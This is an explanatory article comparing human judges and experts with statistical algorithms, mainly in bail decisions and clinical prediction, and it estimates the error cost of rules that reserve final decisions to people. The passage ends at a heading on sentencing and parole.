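# The measured cost of leaving decisions to people when algorithms do better

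## What does it mean to reserve a decision to a person, and how is the cost measured?

Algorithms now help screen job applicants, diagnose illness, assess loans and predict which arrested people will return for trial. In most of these settings a person still makes the final decision, sometimes out of habit and sometimes because a law or policy requires it. Human decision authority is the power to make that decision whatever a machine recommends. Because the algorithm often predicts better than the person, researchers have tried to measure how many extra errors this authority causes and, in some cases, how many it prevents.

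One example is the American bail hearing, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may wait for trial at home or must first put up money. Defendants who cannot pay wait in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the judge also sees a score for the risk of pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm uses the defendant's earlier arrests and convictions, probation or parole status and age at first arrest. Suppose a man has a low score and a recommendation of release. The judge notices that he lives in another state, which the algorithm does not use, doubts that he will return, and sets bail higher than he can pay.

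That is an override, a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a digest of the same study, judges in the city overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. The out-of-state address is an example of private information, relevant facts that the person has and the algorithm lacks. Nobody will learn whether the judge used it well in this case, since a man in jail has no chance to skip his trial. Over many cases, Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who did worse than the algorithm gave too much weight to such addresses, which predict misconduct poorly.

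### Four arrangements

A court with such an algorithm can divide the work in four ways. The judge can decide without seeing the score (the person alone). She can see the score and then decide as she likes, as in the case above (the advised person). The recommendation can take effect unless a judge steps in (the algorithm with human exceptions). Or it can take effect with nobody able to change it (the algorithm alone).

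A human can overrule the machine both when an algorithm advises a person and when an algorithm decides with human exceptions, but the two arrangements differ in what happens if the human does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a gate if the process can produce no decision without her, and a switch if the system runs by itself and she can only stop or redirect it. A self-driving car that waits for the driver's consent before changing lanes treats the driver as a gate. If the same car picks its own route unless the driver objects, the driver is a switch for routing. A mandatory signature makes someone a gate even if she signs everything, because the term describes her position in the process, not how hard she thinks.

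A human-decision rule is a law, policy or design rule that leaves a class of decisions to people whether or not a machine would decide them better. In its strict form, a person must make each decision, either alone or with a machine's advice. Canada's directive on automated decisions is strict for high-impact federal cases, where a human must make the final decision. It is one of 41 policies collected in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Twenty of them restrict only decisions made by "solely" automated means, so it is debatable whether giving a human a veto is enough to satisfy them.

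### Predicting and deciding

A risk score is a forecast, and deciding how to act on it requires a further judgment. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American bail tool, separates these two steps. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested it in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to compute separate scores for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other factors, such as the county's resources, and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. A reasonable judge could reject the recommendation even if the scores were perfectly accurate, because it also depends on someone's decision about how much risk the county should accept.

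In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 20 percent chance of reoffending counts as high risk, or a 45 percent chance, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crime. Data can show what each threshold would lead to, but choosing one is a value judgment.

Kentucky judges had long seen a risk category for each defendant when, in June 2011, the legislature recommended no money bail for everyone in the low and moderate categories. The risk forecast itself did not change. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants just below the boundary of the high-risk category with defendants just above it. Lenient decisions rose below the boundary by 50 percent according to McKay's (2025) account of the work in *Who decides?*, and by 30 to 40 percent according to the abstract of Albright's *The Hidden Effects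 of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame for a bad release from the judge to the legislature.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may disagree with its forecast, or she may accept the forecast and disagree about where to set the cutoff. She may also be pursuing aims that the algorithm never predicted, which researchers call omitted payoffs. A judge passing sentence weighs retribution and deterrence along with the risk of a new crime, so comparing her decisions with an algorithm that predicts only new crimes can make her look mistaken when she is pursuing other aims as well. Bail is easier to study because the law narrows the judge's aims, allowing her to consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct.

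### Counting errors

The table below sorts 1,000 defendants by what they would do if released and by what the algorithm alone would do with them. The numbers are invented.

| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would offend if released | 120 (true positives) | 80 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Would not offend | 160 (false positives) | 640 (true negatives) | 800 |

A false positive here is a harmless person in jail, and a false negative is a person who would offend but is missed. The base rate is the share of people who would offend, 200 in 1,000 or 20 percent. Sensitivity is the share of those 200 whom the algorithm flags, 60 percent, and specificity is the share of the 800 harmless people whom it does not flag, 80 percent.

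The share of correct decisions is a poor summary of performance. It is 76 percent in the table, but a court that released everybody would score 80. The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. Ben-Michael and colleagues recorded new violent crime in about 5 percent of their Wisconsin cases, so a forecaster who never predicted violence there would be right about 95 percent of the time without identifying anyone who went on to commit it. The base rate also affects what share of the people flagged would offend. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 50 offenders in the 1,000, the algorithm would detain 30 of them along with 190 people who would not offend, so 86 percent of those detained would be held by mistake.

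Sensitivity and specificity both change when the court moves its threshold. To compare forecasts without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which measures how well a score separates future offenders from everyone else across all possible thresholds. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six American pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, well above chance but far from perfect.

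To compare decisions, though, one has to weigh the errors. Decision loss is the number of errors, each weighted by how much harm it does. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the harm of a false negative at 1 and let the harm of a false positive, *w*, vary:

loss = false negatives + *w* × false positives

The algorithm in the table has a loss of 80 + 160*w*. A stricter judge who misses only 60 offenders but jails 220 harmless people has a loss of 60 + 220*w*. The two losses are equal when *w* is one third, so the algorithm is the better choice only for someone who thinks a needless jailing does more than a third as much harm as a missed offender. The judge may have forecast badly, or she may only hold a different view of *w*.

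Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The strict judge holds 360 people, so we lower the algorithm's threshold until it also holds 360 and count the errors again. With the number of people in jail fixed, each extra offender a decision-maker releases means one extra person jailed who would not have offended. Because the two errors rise and fall together, the comparison does not depend on *w* and measures only skill at forecasting.

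All this assumes a complete table, but for a real court nobody can fill in the "held" column, because nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have offended if released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier human decision determines which outcomes can be seen. It also affects the people making the decisions. McKay points out that a lender or a judge learns of a mistake only after a lenient choice, when the borrower defaults or the defendant disappears, and that this may push both towards harshness.

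Researchers cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. One of the two main ways around this problem uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release far more people than others. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges help to estimate what those jailed by strict judges would have done. The method requires some extrapolation, since even the most lenient judge jails some people.

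The other method is an experiment. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues showed the judge the risk assessment in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Random assignment makes the proportion of harmless defendants about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 640 harmless people per 1,000 defendants without the score and 650 with it, she must be wrongly holding 10 fewer, even though no one can tell which of the people in jail are harmless. This gives a clean estimate of the advice's effect. The trial gives only a range for how the algorithm would do alone, because a judge decided every case.

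### The cost of a rule, and two gaps

With a measure of loss in hand, the cost of a human-decision rule has a simple definition:

cost = loss under the arrangement the rule requires − loss under the best arrangement it forbids

In the invented court, if both kinds of error count equally, the algorithm alone makes 240 errors per 1,000 cases. For illustration, the judge alone makes 300, the advised judge 270, and the algorithm with human exceptions 235, assuming the exceptions are few and mostly sound. A strict rule forbids the two arrangements in which the algorithm decides by default, the better of which makes 235 errors. The rule therefore adds 35 errors per 1,000 cases if the court keeps an advised judge, and 65 if it also withholds the score from the judge. A later section converts these errors into money.

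The cost can also be negative. If the advised judge had a loss of 220, she and the algorithm together would do better than either alone, which is called complementarity, and letting the algorithm decide alone would be no improvement. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the risk assessment alone would have done worse than the unaided judge, mainly by demanding cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. This result comes from a real court and is the opposite of the usual finding, though they analysed interim data and present it as an illustration of their method.

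People in this debate often confuse two gaps. In the invented court, the judge alone makes 60 more errors than the algorithm alone, and the judge advised by the algorithm makes 30 more. The second gap measures the errors added by leaving the final decision to her, because she already has the algorithm's forecast and can do worse than it only by departing from it. The advice prevents the other 30 errors she would make alone.

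Real studies differ in which gap they measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a well-known simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared judges' past bail decisions with those of a new machine-learning model and estimated that the model could cut crime by defendants on release by up to 24.7 percent. The judges had never seen the model's forecasts, so the figure does not show what would happen if they saw them and kept the final say. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had the final say and could see the algorithm's score and recommendation. Their decisions still led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points above the algorithm's at the same release rate. A tool can outperform unaided judges yet change little when judges receive it as advice, for instance because they ignore it, so evidence about one gap is weak evidence about the other.

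Neither gap measures the effect of a law. Most of the studies observe discretion that an institution allowed, as when a court bought a score and told its judges they were free to disregard it. Few compare places where a law requires a human decision with places where no law does. Green notes that in high-stakes public settings, such as criminal justice and child welfare, a human usually makes the final decision already, so a ban on fully automated decisions often changes nothing. A court that would keep its judges anyway makes the same 35 extra errors with or without the rule. The definition above counts all the gains a rule forbids, so it gives an upper limit on the harm the rule itself causes. The evidence is also weaker because the bail studies had to estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone, using courts where a judge decided every case.

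### Why reserve decisions at all?

One of the two reasons defenders give for human-decision rules is that people catch errors. Angelova and colleagues describe the hope that a person will add private information and correct the algorithm where it goes wrong. The cost of the last word directly tests this claim about outcomes, because if people catch more errors than they introduce, the advised person will have a lower loss than the algorithm alone. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 10 percent of judges passed this test. Green reviews a wider body of research and concludes that people mostly cannot do the job that oversight policies give them.

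The other reason is that deciding has value in itself. Green finds that the policies appeal to human rights and dignity, and reports the argument that justice to an individual requires human judgment wherever a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis. Economists use a narrower idea, the intrinsic value of decision rights, which is what people would give up to decide for themselves, beyond the value of any better result that deciding brings them. The two kinds of value can belong to different people. A patient who chooses her own treatment also bears the consequences, but at a bail hearing the judge decides and the defendant may go to jail. If a human decision has value in itself there, it must be value to the defendant or the public, and the judge's wish to decide counts for little.

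Counting errors cannot refute this second reason, but it does show how many extra errors a person must accept to hold it. In the invented court, someone who defends the strict rule only on grounds of dignity has to hold that a human decision is worth 35 more errors in every 1,000 hearings, some of them new crimes and others harmless people in jail.

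## How often do formulas predict better than experts?

In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies where experts and formulas had forecast the same outcomes. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reported that the formula had equalled or beaten the expert in every study. Meehl had at first scored one study for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.

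The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled from Illinois prisons. He chose 21 facts about each parolee, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, while the count gave a forecast for everybody.

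### The same facts, combined in two ways

Meehl asked only how to combine facts already collected about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts in her head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, also called actuarial or statistical, a fixed rule combines them, so the same facts always produce the same forecast. Both methods can use any kind of fact. A psychologist who forms an impression from a page of test scores is using the clinical method, and a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

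In a 1941 study by Wittman, psychiatrists' impressions were useful, but a formula made better use of them than the psychiatrists did. The formula was a 30-item scale for forecasting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. According to figures Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale put about 81 percent of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome categories, while the psychiatrists, forecasting at a staff conference, got about 45 percent right.

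In many studies the experts also had more information than the formula used. Sarbin (1943) asked counsellors to predict the grades of college freshmen. They had each student's aptitude score and high school record, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. The equation used only the aptitude score and the high school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better, accounting for 8 percentage points more of the variation.

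### Wins and ties

The best-known comparison is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. In each study, the formula and the expert judged the same people, and the formula had no information that the expert lacked. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

The team counted a study as a win for either side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the expert. (Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same project gives 64, 64 and 8.) Formulas therefore beat experts in a little under half the studies and did about as well or better in 94 percent.

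Grove and Meehl count ties between formulas and experts in the formula's favor because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. In most of the studies the experts also had extra information, and some may have needed it to match the formula. But if a rule leaves the decision to a person, a tie in accuracy means the rule adds few or no errors, and its main drawback is the time the person spends.

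The eight studies in which experts predicted better had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which clinicians excel, and they attributed the eight results to chance and the experts' additional information.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies from 56 years of research, all of mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous subset of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than the practitioners. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, the type of formula and the amount of information each side had. It was 17 percent for predictions of violent or criminal behaviour, according to *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a Palo Alto University overview for forensic psychologists.

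The largest gap on an important outcome comes from hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They measured each method by the correlation between its forecast and the later result, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
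| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| College or graduate grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

If forecasts and performance both follow a bell curve, the first row means that an applicant whom the formula rates in the top half would end up in the top half of performers about 65 percent of the time. An applicant whom the expert rates in the top half would do so 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

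Two details weaken the pattern. A formula tends to predict better on the data used to set its weights than on new applicants. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared on two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not pull ahead. The expert figure in the last row comes from only 161 students, and in one of that row's samples, of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted better than the formula, .74 to .54.

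Doctors making diagnoses have done better against formulas than psychologists or recruiters have. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) examined rules that estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. It found few studies, and in those the rules rarely beat the doctors' judgement. Usually one side cleared more patients of the disease and also missed more cases. The authors think the difference mostly comes from how much evidence each side required before calling a patient ill. In terms of decision loss, doctors and rules were applying different values of *w*, the weight on a false alarm, and may have been about equally good at forecasting.

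### Why a crude formula is hard to beat

Inconsistency is a large part of the expert's problem. Kuncel and colleagues explain it with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. Researchers first fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the available facts. They then fit a second formula that predicts the expert's own forecasts from the same facts. This second formula is a model of the judge, because it describes how she usually weighs the evidence. Four numbers then determine how accurate she is:

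- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the best formula's forecasts and the outcomes.
- *G* is the correlation between the forecasts of the two formulas, so it measures how good her usual weights are.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between her actual forecasts and those of her model, so it measures how consistently she applies her weights.
- *C* measures whether her departures from her usual weights pick up anything that the best formula misses.

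judge's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

An invented judge with *R*ₑ = .6, *G* = .9, *R*ₛ = .8 and *C* = 0 makes forecasts that correlate .43 with the outcomes. A model that always applies her weights correlates .54 (*G* × *R*ₑ), and the best formula correlates .60. The model predicts better than the judge it imitates because it uses her knowledge of the evidence without her lapses. Lewis Goldberg reported this result for real experts in 1970, and Kuncel and colleagues count it among the most striking findings of the research.

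Her departures could also contain real insight, and then *C* would be above zero. In this example, *C* would have to exceed about .23 for her to beat her own model and .35 to beat the best formula. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that *C* is typically zero or very small.

Poorly chosen weights reduce a formula's accuracy less than one might expect. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that crude linear models, such as one that gives every fact the same weight, predict nearly as well as carefully fitted ones. Suppose two unrelated facts correlate .4 and .2 with job performance. The best formula gives the first twice the weight of the second and correlates .45 with performance. A formula with equal weights correlates .42. The main requirement is that each fact counts in the right direction. Burgess's tally of 21 factors was an equal-weight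 model.

In 1971, Dawes also compared an admissions committee with a formula that combined ability tests, earlier achievement and the quality of an applicant's undergraduate college. In the figures Kuncel and colleagues collected, the formula's scores correlated .40 with later performance, while the committee's average ratings correlated .19. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the exact gap is uncertain.

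Formulas also benefit from feedback, because their builders must check them against recorded outcomes. Few clinicians record how often their own predictions are right. Grove and Meehl argue that without such a record, people remember the cases in which their intuition was right and forget the others, so experience raises their confidence more than their accuracy. They point out that a clinic could fix this with little extra work, since it already makes the predictions and only needs someone to record how they turn out.

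### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. In it, a sociologist uses an equation to predict who will go to the movies on a given night. Based on Professor X's occupation, age and past habits, the equation gives a .84 probability that he will go this Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone sensible would now predict that he will stay home.

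Private information is most useful when it reveals a rare fact, such as a broken leg, that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl accept that many different facts of this kind might together affect a sizable group of people. Experts often justify departing from a formula by citing such a fact, and a parole board or an admissions committee may sincerely believe it has found one.

The studies test that belief, since in most of them the experts had additional information and could use it freely. When expert and formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their scores must come from the cases where they disagree. If the experts had been right in most of those cases, they would have beaten the formula overall, but they almost never did. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed every student and so had a good chance to learn of a family crisis or a sudden loss of interest, yet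 at best they tied with the equation.

Grove and Meehl say the hip cast is unusual because anyone can confirm that it is there and everyone knows that a person in one does not go out to the movies. Most facts that lead experts to depart from a formula are less certain on both counts. The out-of-state address in the bail example is easy to verify but predicts misconduct poorly, and an interviewer's sense that an applicant lacks drive is hard even to verify.

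Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in the argument. Many disagreements with a formula involve no special fact, because the expert has only weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. These errors could outnumber the well-founded exceptions and hide their value. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised clinicians to follow the formula in general and depart from it only for a clear-cut fact. Letting the formula decide by default would remove the inconsistent weighting and leave only deliberate exceptions. The old studies mostly compared an expert alone with a formula alone, so they cannot show how good those exceptions would be.

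### Objections to the record

Grove and Meehl found that experience and professional training made little difference to how well experts did against formulas. Defenders of clinical judgement have objected that the studies tested weak clinicians or gave them unfamiliar tasks, and some of the judges in the 136 studies did have no experience. But a second meta-analysis from the project that produced Ægisdóttir's paper, also called *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that more experienced ones were more accurate by only 0.12 standard deviations. At that rate, the more experienced of two clinicians would be the more accurate one about 53 percent of the time. The objection about unfamiliar tasks is weakest in hiring, where the experts knew the jobs and organisations.

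Another complaint is that some outcomes were contaminated, meaning that one side's forecast influenced them. In Wittman's study, the therapy staff met after the treatment to judge how well each patient had done, and Grove and Meehl infer that the psychiatrists' forecasts probably influenced some of those judgements. This would have raised the psychiatrists' score, yet they still did much worse than the formula. The same problem may affect the hiring results on advancement, where the gap between formulas and experts was smaller than for job performance. If managers see the assessors' ratings before deciding whom to promote, a high rating can help cause the promotion it predicted.

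Clinicians also object that the studies only asked them to predict what happens to a patient, when their job is to change it. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment always involves predicting that it will improve the patient's chances. They are right, but most of the comparisons tested forecasts of outcomes such as relapse, and a formula that predicts who will relapse may not identify who would benefit from a particular drug. The comparisons therefore support claims about forecasting more strongly than claims about treatment decisions.

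The most substantial challenge comes from structured professional judgement, a method combining rules and judgement that forensic psychologists developed in the 1990s to assess the risk of violence. The evaluator rates a person on a guideline's list of research-supported risk factors, then makes the final risk rating herself instead of using a formula to add up the items. Palo Alto University describes a 2008 survey by Guy of 113 studies in which these final ratings predicted about as well as actuarial tools. Singh, Grann and Fazel reached a similar result in 2011 with 68 studies and 25,980 people. In 2025 Viljoen and colleagues found that both types of structured tool outperform unstructured judgement.

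These results limit what we can conclude from the older studies. When a guideline specifies which facts to consider, letting a person make the final rating seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all, but does not seem to improve it. Both kinds of tool are also far from precise. In a 2012 analysis by Fazel and colleagues, 41 percent of the people rated high-risk for violence went on to commit a violent offence, while 91 percent of those rated low-risk did not. These figures may overstate the tools' accuracy, because Singh, Grann and Fazel later found that studies by a tool's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did.

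## What happened when judges could overrule a risk score?

Sarbin could check his counsellors' forecasts because the freshmen went on to get grades, but a bail court can't observe what the people it jails would have done if released. This missing information can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose two men have the same age and criminal history, and the judge jails the one who has threatened a witness. Only the safer man's behaviour enters the data. An algorithm that learns from those data will treat both men as safe, and a researcher who tests it on released defendants won't see the mistake.

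People who build bail algorithms also can't observe what defendants who were denied bail would have done if released. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) used Pennsylvania court data to compare five ways of treating these cases. They warn that an algorithm trained on such records can pick up bias from past decisions and pass it on to the decisions that will train its successors.

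### Learning from lenient judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with judges in New York City bail cases, where outcomes are known only for released defendants. Suppose cases are assigned at random to a lenient judge, who releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a strict judge, who releases 80. The algorithm can pick 10 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail, which leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. Any difference in crime between the two groups of 80 then reflects how well the algorithm and the strict judge chose whom to jail.

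Researchers can test an algorithm that jails people whom a lenient judge released, but not one that releases people whom every judge jails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail, since no judge will have released them.

The estimate that the algorithm could cut crime by up to a quarter comes from a simulated policy in which it decided whom to jail across the whole caseload, with the same number of people in jail. Violent crime fell along with the other categories. When crime was held constant instead, the jail population fell by up to 42 percent. The policy could achieve these gains while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. But it would release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the totals depend partly on estimates of what those people would have done.

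The team then trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges react to noise as if it were information. Goldberg found something similar when he modelled clinicians.

### Sixty-two judges with the score in front of them

Unlike the New York judges, judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied had seen the algorithm's scores since the mid-2000s. Each defendant got two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases.

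Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the scores and facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Most of the information that judges had and the algorithm did not use was therefore in the report, which the researchers could also read.

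The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The 62 judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random.

Angelova and colleagues wanted to know how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. For this they needed the misconduct rate of everyone below a given risk score, including defendants whom judges had jailed. For each of the 62 judges, they calculated the share of these defendants the judge released and the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released all of them. They repeated this for a series of cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they observed.

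The gap between the judges and the algorithm was 2.4 percentage points, which is 15 percent of the average misconduct rate, or about 300 extra offences a year. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random.

Two other figures in the study support that last result. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everybody, but the rate among those the judges did release was 15.9 percent. On these estimates, the judges' choices about whom to release were, on average, slightly worse than making no choice at all.

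Angelova and colleagues published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the abstract, they repeat that 90 percent of judges do worse than the algorithm, 10 percent do better, and most make overrides no better than random. The 2.4 points, the 15 percent and the 69 percent come from the 2023 working paper. The 69 percent is the least certain of these figures, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 42 percent. The 90 percent has a standard error of 6 points.

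### Could the estimate be wrong?

The result depends on the extended line. Without it, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes that every jailed defendant would have behaved or that every one would have offended. Lenient judges narrow that range a great deal, because at the lower risk scores at least one judge generally released everyone. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

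The judges might also have had goals other than a low overall misconduct rate. A judge who cares mainly about preventing violence will look unskilled if most of the failures counted against her are missed court dates. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent arrests. When they weighted each offence by its estimated social cost, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. To check whether judges favoured certain kinds of defendant, the researchers also split the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74 percent of judges did worse in every group.

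Luck is also a poor explanation. Judges whose first half of cases predicted that they would do one point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

### What the better judges did differently

Estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them reliably, so Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into two groups. The low-skill group contains judges with at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group contains everyone else, so it may include some who do worse than the algorithm too. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

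Judges in the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at the same risk scores. The groups did not differ by experience, politics, gender, race or whether judges had a law degree, but only by law enforcement background. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The researchers then modelled each group's decisions from facts the algorithm also used, much as Goldberg had modelled clinicians. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. Low-skill judges did worse than their own model, as the psychology would predict, but high-skill judges did better than theirs. The high-skill judges' *C* in the lens model was therefore above zero, meaning that their departures from their model held insight of the kind Karelaia and Hogarth found to be typically absent.

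Low-skill judges had the same private information but used it badly. They gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses and were harder on people with no telephone number, which also does little to predict misconduct. They were easier on people charged with violence against an adult, or flagged by the pretrial officer as a particular risk, although both predict misconduct. These habits explain little of the gap, since a model that included the private facts on the report accounted for only about 1 of the low-skill judges' 3.5 extra points. Most of the rest came from decisions that followed no pattern the researchers could find.

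One source of that noise was the cases judges had recently heard. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent felony while out on pretrial release. The case had no bearing on the other defendants, and usually a different judge had released the person. Over the next four shifts, the release rate of low-skill judges fell by 5.6 percentage points, while that of high-skill judges hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop was mainly among defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white ones. Misconduct among those released stayed about the same, so the extra detentions seem to have done little for safety.

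The groups also differed in the conditions they attached to release. At the same risk score, low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail, though the risk report had no information about what a defendant could afford. High-skill judges were more likely to order supervision, or treatment for drugs and alcohol. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. This part of the study is only suggestive. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from changing what defendants do rather than from predicting it.

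Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release rates than the algorithm did.

Pressing judges to follow an algorithm's recommendations does not seem to turn bad judges into good ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Fear of bad headlines pushes judges towards only the recommendations that put more people in jail.

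### A trial in Wisconsin

In the Dane County experiment, a random draw decided which cases came with a risk score. Ben-Michael and colleagues first took the 943 cases without a score and compared the judge's decisions with what the Public Safety Assessment would have recommended.

| | Tool recommends release without deposit | Tool recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without deposit | 510 | 195 |
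| Judge required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In the half of the trial where the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, she required cash bail in 25 percent of cases, while the tool would have required it in 36 percent. In the other half, where she saw the recommendation, she agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often. She still required cash in about 26 percent of cases, and the share of wrong decisions did not change. Requiring cash needlessly counts as a false positive here, although it does not always mean jail, since some defendants pay.

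No defendant in the trial got a decision from the tool alone, but the table still allows a partial comparison of the tool with the judge. Their errors can differ only where they disagree. The judge released 195 people against the tool's recommendation, and the records show which of them misbehaved. The judge did not release another 89 people whom the tool recommended releasing, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The assumption most favourable to the tool is that all 89 would have behaved, which makes the judge wrong about every one. If, for illustration, 39 of the 195 missed court, the judge was wrong about 39 + 89 = 128 people and the tool was wrong about the other 156 of the 195. Even under that assumption, the tool would make 28 more errors than the judge.

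Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real outcomes and used the random assignment to narrow the range further. The tool alone made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not she had seen the score. This was true for both missed court dates and new violent crime. A large language model of the time also did worse than the judge when tested in place of the tool.

These comparisons treat a needless demand for cash and a missed offender as equally bad, and a different weighting can change the result. In the worked example, if a needless demand for cash counts half as much as a missed offender, the tool's loss is 78 and the judge's could be as high as 83.5, so the tool might be better. Violent crime is an especially hard test for a strict tool because it is so rare. If only violent crime counts, a rule that demands cash from 36 percent of defendants must be wrong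 about most of them.

### Sentencing and parole

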